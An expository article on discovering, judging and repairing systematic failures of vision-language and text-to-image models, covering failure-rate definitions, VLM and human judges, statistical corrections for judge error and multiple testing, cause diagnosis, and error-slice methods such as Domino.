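# Finding and correcting systematic failures of multimodal models with little human feedback

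## Multimodal models, systematic failures and the cost of human judgement

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that handles more than one kind of data. Many combine images with text, for example to answer questions about a photograph or draw a picture from a written prompt. All of them make mistakes, and some of the mistakes follow a pattern. A model may answer most questions about street scenes correctly but repeatedly fail when fog and a distant barrier appear together. Finding such a pattern takes many tests, and a person often has to look at an output to know that it is wrong. People are slower and more expensive than the models they would have to check, so researchers automate most of the search and try to reserve human judgement for cases where it makes a difference.

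### Where image and text meet

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text together and either scores how well they match or answers in words. OpenAI's CLIP is of the scoring kind. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) jointly trained its two networks, called encoders, which turn an image and a sentence into separate lists of numbers. Each list is an embedding, a point in a high-dimensional space where, after training, inputs with related content lie close together. The two encoders learned a shared space from 400 million image–text pairs, in batches of N = 32,768. Each batch allows N² pairings of an image with a text, and training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs while lowering that of the N² − N false ones. (The cosine similarity of embeddings u and v is u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 if they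 point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) CLIP compares the image and text only at the end, in a single number. If an encoder has dropped a detail, such as how many dogs the picture contains, the score cannot reflect it.

A question-answering VLM combines image and text earlier. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has a vision encoder, a small network called a merger and a large language model. The merger compresses each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token, a vector the same size as those that represent pieces of words. In the preceding model, Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors then enter the language model's context like any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Attention, the operation through which a transformer computes each token from the others, mixes question and image layer by layer.

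A wrong answer can arise on either side of that meeting point. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) found that two small Qwen3-VL models lost much of the spatial information in a scene after it had reached the language model. A linear readout of the language model's internal states recovered where objects stood on the ground about as well as a readout of exact pixel measurements did. Yet when the same models drew a map of the scene from above, the maps kept only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true ratio of depth to width.

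Text-to-image models do the reverse, producing a picture from text. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to form a picture. *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) explains that the denoising network does not process text by itself, so a separate text encoder, such as CLIP's, turns the prompt into vectors, which enter the network through cross-attention. At each step, the network computes the parts of the picture partly from these vectors. Newer designs join prompt tokens and image tokens in one sequence and run attention over both. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines two models of this type, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, alongside Infinity-2B, which predicts image tokens from coarse to fine instead of using diffusion. A tester usually controls only the prompt, and each run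 from new noise gives a different picture, so a single picture is weak evidence about the model.

### From a single error to a systematic failure

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, put VLMs in charge of a car in a driving simulator. In one scene, Gemini 3 Flash recommended slowing down for a cyclist ahead, with the explanation that the cyclist was not close enough to require a stop, and the car hit the cyclist. This single error might come from the lighting or from chance in how the model picks its words. It becomes evidence of a systematic failure if the tester keeps the cyclist, varies everything else, and the model keeps making the same wrong recommendation.

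The definition makes this exact. A concept is a property of an input that a person can name and a tester can vary, such as rain, rotation or a profession. Let C be a set of concepts, D(C) the distribution of inputs that contain all of them, and M the target model, the one whose failures somebody is looking for. The failure rate of C is

$$f(C) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D(C)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{M(x) \text{ is wrong}\}\right],$$

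where the bracket is 1 for a wrong output and 0 otherwise, so that f(C) is the expected share of wrong outputs. C is a systematic failure if f(C) ≥ t for a threshold t that the tester chooses.

Nobody can compute f(C) exactly, because the number of possible images containing a cyclist is unlimited, so testers draw a few inputs and estimate it from the share that fails. Chaudhary and colleagues drew five per concept set and set t at 60%, so three wrong answers were enough to flag a set. With so few inputs, a set on which the model really fails one time in five would still reach three failures with a probability of about 6%, and 200 such sets would produce about a dozen false alarms. The team therefore retested the ten highest-scoring sets for each model, using 20 new scenes per set.

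The threshold also means little without the background rate. On randomly composed driving scenes in the same experiments, Gemini 3 Flash at its medium thinking level answered wrongly 9.5% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 45.1% of the time. A concept set with a failure rate of 60% is therefore about six times Gemini's background rate, but only about a third higher than Haiku's.

Not every output is plainly right or wrong, and *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) uses a looser test that allows for degrees. The test scores the output that people specified and the model's own output, and counts a failure under C when the difference exceeds a margin ε. If right outputs score 1, wrong outputs score 0 and the margin is below 1, the test flags the same outputs as the indicator in the formula above.

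### Error, bias and misalignment

In the definition, "wrong" covers errors, bias and misalignment. An error is an output that contradicts a right answer, such as counting five cups when there are four on the table. Bias means that outputs differ across groups when they should not, which may not be visible in any single output. If a text-to-image model draws a man for the prompt "a scientist", that picture fits the prompt, and the bias appears only when many pictures are compared. Sagar and colleagues, for example, found that Stable Diffusion v1-4, an early open image generator, drew more men than women for the professions they tested. To apply f(C) to bias, one has to judge batches of outputs, and somebody has to decide which distribution would be acceptable, such as equal shares or the shares in the actual workforce. Misalignment covers other outputs that people do not want even though no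 label contradicts them, such as an image that contains everything the prompt named but looks botched.

These kinds of failure differ in how much human judgement they require. A label or a rule can determine whether an output is an error. For bias, a person has to set the norm, but a program can then do the counting, at least where it can recognise the groups. For misalignment, people or a stand-in for them have to judge every output.

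Whether a model's response counts as an error depends on the rules written down for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called for an emergency stop because of a distant barrier in fog, and Chaudhary and colleagues could score this as an error because their rules specified the right action for every scene. Without such rules, whether the stop was wrong would depend on how much caution passengers want.

### Patterned failures in 2026 models

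Newer and larger models still fail systematically. In an ordinary photograph, the object that looks taller usually is taller, so a model that compares sizes on the flat picture will score well without working out depth. Dan rendered scenes in which the flat picture points to the right answer for exactly half the statements and to the wrong answer for the other half. On items of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% correctly where the picture helped and 61.0% where it misled, a gap of 35.0 points. The gap was 24.7 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 21.3 for Claude Opus 5.5.

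The worst results came on questions about whether one object would fit through the gap between two others. When the picture was misleading, GPT-5.5 got 33% right, worse than a coin toss would do. If C is "a question about fitting, with a misleading picture", GPT-5.5's failure rate f(C) is 67%, compared with 21.5% over all medium items. For Opus 5.5, the figures are about 32% and 14%. With a fixed threshold of 60%, GPT-5.5's result would count as a systematic failure but Opus 5.5's would not, even though Opus 5.5 fails on these questions at more than double its average rate.

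These results depend partly on reasoning effort, which was set low. At high effort, GPT-5.5 rose from 33% to 57% on those misleading items, and the gap for Opus 5.5 on questions about fitting fell from 32 points to 10. The scenes are also artificial, although photographs from an existing benchmark, CV-Bench, gave gaps of 10 to 22 points where the object lower in the frame was the farther one. A random test set would have mostly missed the failure, because when Dan placed objects at random, the flat picture agreed with the truth on 82 to 99% of candidate statements for four of the five relations.

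Multimodal models are also poor at counting. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks that people find easy, and none got more than 60% right at counting objects in images. The best image generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and GPT-Image-2, met the request in 54.8% and 51.2% of cases. Students had submitted the questions because chatbots of October 2025 got them wrong, so the scores measure how much of an old weakness persists, not how often models fail in everyday use. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) avoids that selection by generating puzzles with a program. Asked how many cubes a partly hidden tower contains, GPT-5.5 was right 33.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 18.7%, while 30 people averaged 68.8% on a smaller sample.

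A model with low scores could be failing at random, so predictable errors are better evidence of a pattern. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict, from the image and question alone, whether a given VLM would answer wrongly. Given one question the VLM failed and one it answered correctly, the classifier assigned the failed one the higher risk about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also sorted errors into 12 categories and found that when two models failed on the same question, the categories matched in 71 to 76% of cases. This match is weaker evidence because one model, GPT-5, assigned all the labels, and a question that begins "how many" will tend to produce a counting error whichever model answers it. The three VLMs were also small (GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude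 4.5 Haiku).

### Why nobody can test everything

A list of 30 concepts for driving scenes, each either present or absent, gives 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Chaudhary and colleagues used a list of this length. With a budget of 1,000 queries per model and five queries per combination, they tested 200 combinations, roughly one in five million, in three to four hours. Testing every combination at the same pace would take about two thousand years. Rules that exclude impossible scenes, such as rain under a clear sky, reduce the number, but still leave too many to test.

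Testing the 30 concepts one at a time would take little effort, but it gives wrong answers because concepts interact. If an obstruction and a traffic cone acted independently, the two together would have caused failures in 39.7% of scenes, but the measured rate was 5.7%. A barrier under a cloudy sky caused failures 15.6 percentage points more often than independence predicts.

Human testers can instead search for failures by intuition, and several well-known benchmarks began this way. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, object that this is costly and that people look at the salient objects in an image and overlook small details. Judging is expensive even when a machine does the searching. To check their automatic judge, the team paid for five human annotations per example, on 2,000 examples for whether the question was valid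 and 1,200 for whether the answer was correct. That is 16,000 judgements if every example received all five.

### The loop, and where a person can step in

Most work on the problem follows some version of the same loop. Sagar and colleagues name three stages: discover, summarise and restructure. Separating out judging and feedback gives six steps.

1. Search for inputs on which the target model is likely to fail. The search itself runs without people, but a person chooses the concepts beforehand.
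2. Judge each output, by a label, a rule, a similarity score, another model or a person. These differ a good deal in reliability.
3. Summarise the failures, so that a person sees a few described groups instead of thousands of cases.
4. Take feedback. Here a person picks the failures that matter, or marks which outputs are better.
5. Repair the model, its training data or its prompt. People may supply corrected examples.
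6. Search again, to see whether the failure has gone and whether another has grown. A person decides when to stop.

The amount of human feedback needed depends on the step at which people give it. When Sagar and colleagues had people score generated images at step 2, they collected 1,000 scores for a search over 27 combinations of words. At step 4 they ask for only one to four answers in total, because each choice covers a whole region of inputs rather than a single image. The person choosing can also use knowledge that no dataset contains. In their example, an object detector fails equally in snow and in rain, and someone who knows that the car will drive in a tropical city can choose to have only the rain failures repaired. However, a person who sees only a summary cannot correct what the search missed or the judge got wrong.

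Several of the search methods use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program's policy is the rule it uses to pick the next action in a given situation, and the reward is the number it receives afterwards. In a search for failures, the reward is high when the target model does badly. Jain and colleagues use a VLM as the policy. It writes questions about a photograph and receives a reward when a question is valid and the target model answers it wrongly.

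Such a program must choose between exploitation and exploration. If it has learned that fog causes failures, it can exploit this by testing more fog, but it will collect a long list of near-identical failures and, if it does nothing else, never find a second weakness. It can instead explore by testing untried inputs, but most of these will reveal no failures, and exploring alone amounts to random search.

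For the repair the usual tool is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, and it can damage what the model already does well. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. Where a layer used to compute W₀x from its input x, it now computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

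and only A and B change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16, together some 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A few dozen or a few hundred examples can move so small an addition without retraining the rest.

However, even a small LoRA update affects more than the failure being repaired, because it adds the term BAx to the computation for every input, including unrelated ones. After Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with LoRA, the combination of words that most often led to failure changed from a distinct artist in a research centre to a distinct scientist in a corporate office.

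## Deciding whether and why an output failed

An estimate of a failure rate is only as reliable as the judge that decides which outputs are wrong. Some judges take almost no resources to run but can check very little. Others can check anything but make mistakes, so their error rates have to be measured before their verdicts are used.

### Labels and rules

A program can compare the target model's answer with a dataset label, which is an answer written in advance. The comparison takes almost no effort, but it only works for inputs in the dataset, and a flawed label can make the result wrong. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answered "water" to the question "Where is the girl?" The label was "beach", so the answer counted as an error, although a girl at the beach may well be in the water. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based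 VQA Benchmarks* (Ma, Rayeed and colleagues, 2026) audits and repairs benchmarks whose questions need outside knowledge.

Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to compare the response with the accepted answers where exact matching was insufficient, but Llama makes errors too. Labeling an answer right or wrong also doesn't show whether the multimodal model used the image. The paper replaces each image with a white canvas and removes every question that any of its four models still answers correctly. This step and the removal of yes/no and either/or questions reduce the set from 10,700 questions to 6,979.

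A rule can judge unlabelled inputs if the contents of the scene are known. A driving simulator provides them because the program placed every object, but for a generated image, other networks have to determine the contents first. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts that forbid something, such as a horse that must not be behind a computer mouse. One network finds the horse and the mouse, a second traces their outlines, and a third estimates depth. A rule then compares the depths and fails the image if the horse is behind the mouse or if either object is missing, so a generator cannot pass by leaving the horse out. Scoring an image takes 0.78 seconds and 6.3 GiB of graphics memory, and the result shows which requirement the image violated.

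Most errors of this kind of judge come from its detector. *GenEval* (2023), an earlier detector-based test, had trouble with clip art, objects with holes, and overlapping objects of the same type. According to *DynEval* (2026), its detector often misses plainly visible objects. Elfatairy and colleagues' rules also err when measurements are ambiguous. If the depths are too close to tell which object is behind the other, a prompt that forbids "behind" passes by default.

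### Similarity scores and VLM judges

An image–text similarity score, such as the one CLIP computes for a picture and its prompt, takes little compute and needs no labels or rules. But someone has to choose the threshold below which an image fails, and a single number does not show what went wrong. On 860 images where five annotators all agreed, CLIPScore, the standard score of this type, matched them 87% of the time and *GenEval*'s detector 91%. Such scores do much worse on negation. Elfatairy and colleagues compared six similarity and reward scores with human labels, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The best of the six reached 0.277, compared with 0.651 for the detector rules.

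A second VLM can judge almost anything. It receives the image, the prompt or question, the output and some instructions, and returns a verdict or a grade. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) moved towards this approach with VQAScore, which takes the image–text score from a question-answering model. VQAScore tracked human judgement better than earlier scores did. The drawback of VLM judges is the memory and time they need. The open ones that came close to Elfatairy and colleagues' detector rules needed 16.8 to 73 GiB and between 0.5 and 3.3 seconds per image.

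How the tester words the question matters more than the size of the judge. Elfatairy and colleagues measured agreement on 600 images with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen3-VL-32B reached 0.48 when one question covered the whole prompt and 0.74 when each object and each statement had its own question. Using the 32-billion-parameter version instead of the 8-billion one raised κ by less than 0.05. Asking "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?" lowered κ for all eight judges, by up to 0.19. The detector rules scored 0.72, but the team had fitted some thresholds on 140 images with human labels, which may have inflated that score.

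Recent studies differ widely on how well VLM judges agree with people, partly because they give the judges different tasks. Judges do well on short checklists. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Doubao 1.8 each matched the majority of five annotators on about 85% of 5,924 yes/no decisions, and the open Qwen3-VL-32B matched it on 80%. Judges' scores for whole images can also follow human ratings closely. *VIF-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.78 between GPT-5 and people on 168 images, compared with 0.80 between people, and *YANAMI* (2026) reports correlations above 0.80 on 100 outputs from each of three models.

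Choosing the better of two answers was harder for the model judges of 2025. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tested judges on 5,211 expert-annotated pairs, and the best reached 72% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In *BrowserArena* (2025), judges picked the better of two web-browsing agents or called a tie. GPT-4o agreed with people 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%. GPT-4o did better, at 79%, when it saw the text record without screen recordings, though that comparison covers just 25 tasks.

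VLM judges are weakest at grading on a scale. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), three VLMs graded answers from 1 to 5 across 14 kinds of task. They gave the same grade as the human annotator in only 32 to 34% of cases and were off by two or more points in 24 to 30%. They often gave a grade near 3 to answers that the annotator graded 1, so a tester who counts grades of 1 and 2 as failures would miss many of the worst outputs. The VLMs also ranked answers less well than the title suggests, with correlations of only 0.30 to 0.46. Some of the disagreement may be due to the human grades, because only one annotator graded each answer.

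Agreement also varies with the type of defect. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the VLM's ratings of prompt relevance followed people's about as well as people's followed each other's, but the VLM was too lenient about unreadable text, glitches at object boundaries and misaligned layouts. GPT-4o was too strict in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), which compared it with human annotators on 120 descriptions of scientific figures. It found 98% of the cases in which people saw something missing, but the reported F1 of 0.60 implies that people agreed with fewer than half of the omissions it flagged. Agreement can also depend on the system being tested. *M4-RAG* (2025) measured agreement between a VLM judge and five raters at 0.66 for one retrieval model and 0.43 for another.

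A judge whose scores correlate highly with people's can still miscount failures. If it graded every output exactly one point higher than people do, the correlation would be perfect, but it would still pass outputs that people reject.

### Human raters

Most studies treat the majority vote of several people as the truth, which requires many judgements. Elfatairy and colleagues had 36 annotators, three per image, answer one question for each object and each statement. With an average of 4.66 questions per image, 600 images require about 8,400 answers.

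People also disagree with each other. In *GenEval*, two annotators gave the same verdict 88% of the time. In *NegT2IBench*, a single annotator agreed with the majority of the other two at a κ of 0.66, compared with 0.72 for the detector. The detector was measured against the majority of three annotators, which is less noisy than the majority of two used for each person, so its higher κ does not mean that it is more accurate than people.

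### Correcting for a judge's errors

Two numbers describe a judge that only passes or flags outputs. Its sensitivity s is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate r is the share of right outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags

$$\text{observed} = s\,p + r\,(1-p).$$

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the target model fails 30% of the time and that the judge catches 85% of failures but wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. It then flags 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 39.5% of outputs, and 14 points of that, or about 35% of the flagged cases, are false. Solving the equation for p removes the bias:

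$$p = \frac{\text{observed} - r}{s - r} = \frac{0.395 - 0.20}{0.85 - 0.20} = 0.30.$$

These numbers are worse than a good current judge's, but not unreasonably so. The agreement figures in *NegT2IBench* imply that its detector rules catch about 88% of failures and wrongly flag 15% of acceptable images. Qwen3-VL-32B, asked one question per element, catches about 92% of failures and wrongly flags about 18% of acceptable images.

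Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in s and r. To estimate s and r, people label a calibration sample that the judge has also labelled. With the illustrative judge and 200 human labels, half on failures and half on correct answers, the paper's variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 30% ± 9 points, however many outputs the judge labels. Moving more of the human labels to correct answers, where most of the uncertainty lies in this example, narrows the interval to about ± 8 points.

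*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used only 164 human-labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes that the model's error rates were the same across all the pairs.

The correction fixes the estimated failure rate but not the individual flags. In the example, about a third of the flagged "failures" were right answers, and anyone who fine-tunes on the flagged cases trains on those too. The share of false flags rises as the target model improves. With the same judge and a true failure rate of 5%, 82% of flags are false. *GenEval*'s judge may also have produced a high share of false flags. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 recheck 227 images from its own system that *GenEval*'s judge had marked as failures, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190. GPT-5.5 is also fallible, so those 190 are not confirmed errors by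 *GenEval*'s judge.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction fails. The formula divides by s − r, so the estimates are very unstable if the judge flags right and wrong outputs at similar rates. The correction can also bias a comparison between two target models if s and r differ between them and the tester calibrates the judge on only one. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had an s − r of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's, and Fiedler found a case in which the corrected comparison favoured the worse model with high confidence. His data are text-only, but the same problem could arise when comparing a model before and after a repair, so the tester should calibrate the judge on both versions.

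### Failures found by chance

Even a perfect judge leaves sampling noise. Suppose that a concept set has a true failure rate of 0.3 and that a tester draws 10 inputs and flags the set if at least 7 fail. The binomial distribution gives

$$P(X \ge 7) = \sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.0106.$$

At an error rate of about 1%, a search that tests 10,000 such sets will report about 106 systematic failures that do not exist. The illustrative judge's errors raise each input's chance of being flagged from 30% to 39.5%, which raises the probability of 7 or more flags to about 5.1% and the number of false discoveries to about 510.

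The simplest remedy is to retest the flagged sets on new inputs, as Chaudhary and colleagues did. The old results cannot be reused, because the search selected those sets for their many failures. With a perfect judge, about one of the 106 would reach at least 7 failures in a second sample of 10. However, a set that really fails 70% of the time has only a 65% chance of reaching that threshold again, so the second sample should be larger than the first. Retesting does not correct for a judge that makes the same mistake every time. If the judge misreads foggy pictures, fog will look like a systematic failure in every new sample.

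A tester can also require stronger evidence when running more tests. A set's p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad if the set fails only at the background rate. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted probability of even one false discovery by the number of tests. If that probability is 5% and there are 10,000 sets, each set needs a p-value below 0.000005. With a 30% background rate, ten failures out of ten are not enough, since 0.3¹⁰ is about 0.0000059. If only 200 sets go on to a second round with 20 new inputs each, the limit becomes 0.00025, and 15 failures are enough.

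The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false discoveries instead of the chance of having any. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k/m × 0.05, and accepts the first k sets. This suits a search for failures because a few false leads among many real ones do little harm if a person checks them before anyone changes the model.

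### Failing to see, to recognise or to know

Once a failure is established, its cause matters because the same wrong answer can call for quite different repairs. Vo and colleagues asked questions such as where the insect in a picture is native to. A model may get this wrong because the picture is too poor, because it does not recognise the insect, or because it does not have the fact. To separate these cases, they put further questions to the same model:

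1. Is this a pale tussock moth? The model has to say yes to the right name and no to three other insects. Random answers would pass one time in 16. If the model fails, the case counts as an unknown entity.
2. Where is this insect native to? A right answer counts as a success.
3. Where is the pale tussock moth native to? If the model was wrong before but is right now, the case counts as an unrecallable fact, and if it is still wrong, as an unknown fact.

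They ran this on four open VLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The ranges in the table are across models.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Success (best model) | 20.8% | 34.9% |

Lack of knowledge was thus the most common outcome, ahead of failure to recognise what was in the picture. These shares may not hold in everyday use, because the team had removed every question that could be answered without the image. The boundaries between categories are also imprecise. If a model can confirm a moth's name but could not have produced it, the case counts as an "unrecallable fact", although the failure is partly one of recognition. If the Llama judge wrongly rejects a correct answer twice, the case counts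 as an "unknown fact".

Other evidence suggests that models store facts they cannot recall from an image. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared 14 VLMs with the language models they were built on and found that 11 recalled facts worse from an image than their base models did from text.

The datasets contained mostly clear images, so Vo and colleagues tested poor ones separately. They took pictures that a model recognised and added blur, noise and compression until it no longer recognised them. A small classifier using the model's internal states distinguished these cases from unknown entities with a score of 97.0, where guessing gives 31.4. It was barely better than guessing at distinguishing unknown from unrecallable facts (53.5 against 49.8). Artificial damage is probably easier to detect than an awkward camera angle or a partly hidden object.

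The classifiers' output then determined which remedy GPT-5 applied: cleaning up the image, naming and describing the entity, putting its name into the question, or supplying relevant facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Most of that gain usually came from supplying facts, which can come close to giving away the answer. The gain is also measured against no help at all, so it does not show how much the diagnosis contributed. Matching the repair to the cause still makes sense. A model that knows a fact but fails to recall it needs only a prompt that has it name the object first. If the model doesn't know the fact, it needs retrieval or new training data, and better images would not help.

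### When the right object is not enough

A model can find the right object and still answer a question about its relations or attributes incorrectly. Gupta and colleagues call this vision–operation misalignment. They took 500 questions for each of seven operations from GQA, a dataset that breaks each question into steps and marks the relevant objects. While Qwen2.5-VL-3B processed a question, they overwrote the internal states belonging to the relevant object with an average over the image and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer dropped. A large drop means the model was relying on the object.

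For questions that depend on finding an object, the drop was 0.98 when the model answered correctly and 0.49 when it did not, so it apparently made little use of the object in the failed cases. For questions about relations, such as what stands to the right of the refrigerator, the drop was 0.89 for correct answers and 1.12 for wrong ones. The model relied on the object more when it was wrong, which suggests that it failed to work out the relation. This difference is small (0.17 standard deviations), but blocking the answer's direct attention to the object gave a larger one (0.32). The relation result remained significant after both the Bonferroni and the Benjamini–Hochberg corrections.

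When the question was about a property or whether something was present, the model relied on the object about equally in its right and wrong answers, and the errors seemed to arise mainly as it formed the answer. On the remaining two operations, filtering by an attribute and choosing between two options, the model was about 90% accurate and depended little on the object. When the picture was replaced by plain grey or noise, the model kept 66% of its accuracy on filtering questions but only 32% on relations. Checking against labels would therefore mark most of the filtering answers correct, even though the model had partly guessed them from the wording.

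This suggests training the model on more varied objects when it fails to find them, on relations between familiar objects when it finds them but reasons badly, and on the same question with contrasting pictures when it guesses. However, Gupta and colleagues did not test any repairs, and only part of the diagnosis carried over to a second model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the effects for finding objects and for relations disappeared.

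In image generation, the equivalent is to check each part of the prompt separately. *KnowVis* (2026) did this for pictures that have to show factual knowledge, such as scientific diagrams, and found that models got the objects right more often than their relations or labels. Training on more pictures of the objects would probably do little to fix the relations and labels. Elfatairy and colleagues found that in 41.5% of the failed statements across eleven models, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out. An obvious possible cause is that the text encoder loses the word "not", so they gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained to handle negation, but its accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

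## Finding groups of errors in data that already exist

The easiest way to search for systematic failures is to run the target model once over an existing labelled dataset, check each output against its label, and look for what the wrong outputs have in common. However, the dataset often does not record the property that the errors share. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that were trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but came to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The models often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who still needed treatment. A simple query of the data will not reveal this pattern unless somebody has recorded whether a drain is visible in each X-ray.

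### What makes a subset an error slice

An error slice is a coherent subset of a dataset on which the model's error rate is well above its average. If the subset S contains inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, its error rate is

$$e(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\{M(x_i) \neq y_i\},$$

and S is an error slice if

$$e(S) - e(R) > \tau,$$

where R is a reference set and τ a margin that the tester chooses. Eyuboglu and colleagues take everything outside the slice as R and set τ at 10 percentage points. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, take the whole dataset and set it at 20. When some classes are harder than others, it makes more sense to use the slice's own class. If a classifier gets 40% of all cats wrong and 10% of everything else, a slice of white cats with 40% errors is no worse than cats in general.

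A slice must be coherent because a subset made up of all the model's errors has an error rate of 100% but doesn't help predict the next error. If the members of a slice S share a concept C, such as a cat's white coat, then e(S) estimates the failure rate f(C) from whichever images of white cats the dataset contains.

### Clustering first, naming afterwards

The older family of methods groups images before anyone knows what the groups have in common. Domino begins by turning every image into a CLIP embedding. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clusters. Each cluster j has a share pⱼ of the data, a bell-shaped region of the embedding space with centre μⱼ and spread Σⱼ, and its own probabilities Pⱼ for the true labels and for the target model's predictions. The fitting procedure adjusts all of these to maximise

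$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} p_j\;\mathcal{N}(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;P_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\;P_j(\hat{y}_i)^{\gamma},$$

where zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its label and ŷᵢ the prediction. With γ at zero, the labels and predictions drop out and the clusters contain images that merely look alike. A large γ gives clusters that share one type of error, such as seeing a bird where there is none, even if the pictures have little else in common. The tester has to find a value in between.

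Domino names a cluster by averaging the cluster's embeddings, subtracting the average embedding of its most common class, and searching a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding is closest in direction to the result. The subtraction removes what the whole class shares, so a cluster of misclassified cat images isn't just named "cat".

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use a single linear boundary for each class instead of clusters. They train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the images in the class that the target model got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to the boundary runs from easy images to hard ones, and the images furthest toward the hard end are the clearest examples of the failure. The class has a consistent failure if the classifier predicts errors well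 on images it has not seen, while accuracy close to guessing means that the errors have no simple pattern in this space.

Captions live in the same space, so the direction can also supply a description. Suppose r is the embedding of a plain caption, "a photo of a person", and c that of a more specific one, "a photo of a person with a moustache". The method scores

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r\rVert},$$

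which isolates what the extra words add, and picks the captions for which this vector points furthest towards the hard side.

Both teams tested their methods mainly on failures they had planted. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, a classifier did badly on a known slice because the slice was rare in training, because the data contained a misleading correlation, or because many of the slice's labels were wrong. Domino identified 36% of the slices, and earlier methods no more than 23%. For photographs, it ranked the right name or a synonym first in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. That is a good result given that it had thousands of phrases to choose from, but a tester who relied on Domino would still have missed most of the failures. For slices caused by a misleading correlation, a crude baseline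 that grouped photographs by true and predicted label did better than Domino's clustering.

The linear method did well on easier tests. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues trained a model to tell old faces from young ones on data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as errors. In another test, they removed most examples of one animal or object type from each of 20 groups, and the method ranked the right type first in 80% of the groups. Each group had only five candidate names, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

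The method also found a pattern that nobody had planted. Among chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs, 38% were taken with the beam entering from the front, but these made up 55% of the model's errors in this class and 60% of the flagged images. X-rays taken with the beam entering from behind are clearer but require a patient who is well enough to stand, so the model may have been treating the patient's position as a sign of illness.

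One direction per class can represent only one failure, and Jain, Lawrence and colleagues note that their method finds only the most prominent one. If a model fails on white cats outdoors and, for an unrelated reason, on black cats in dark rooms, the boundary will either follow the larger group or run between the two, where it is useless.

### Why clusters are hard to read

Two images can lie close together in CLIP's space because they share an object, a background, a style, or some mixture of these. A clustering algorithm may therefore group images by the make of the car when the tester cares about the weather. Chen and colleagues name this entanglement of attributes as the main reason clusters so often lack a common theme.

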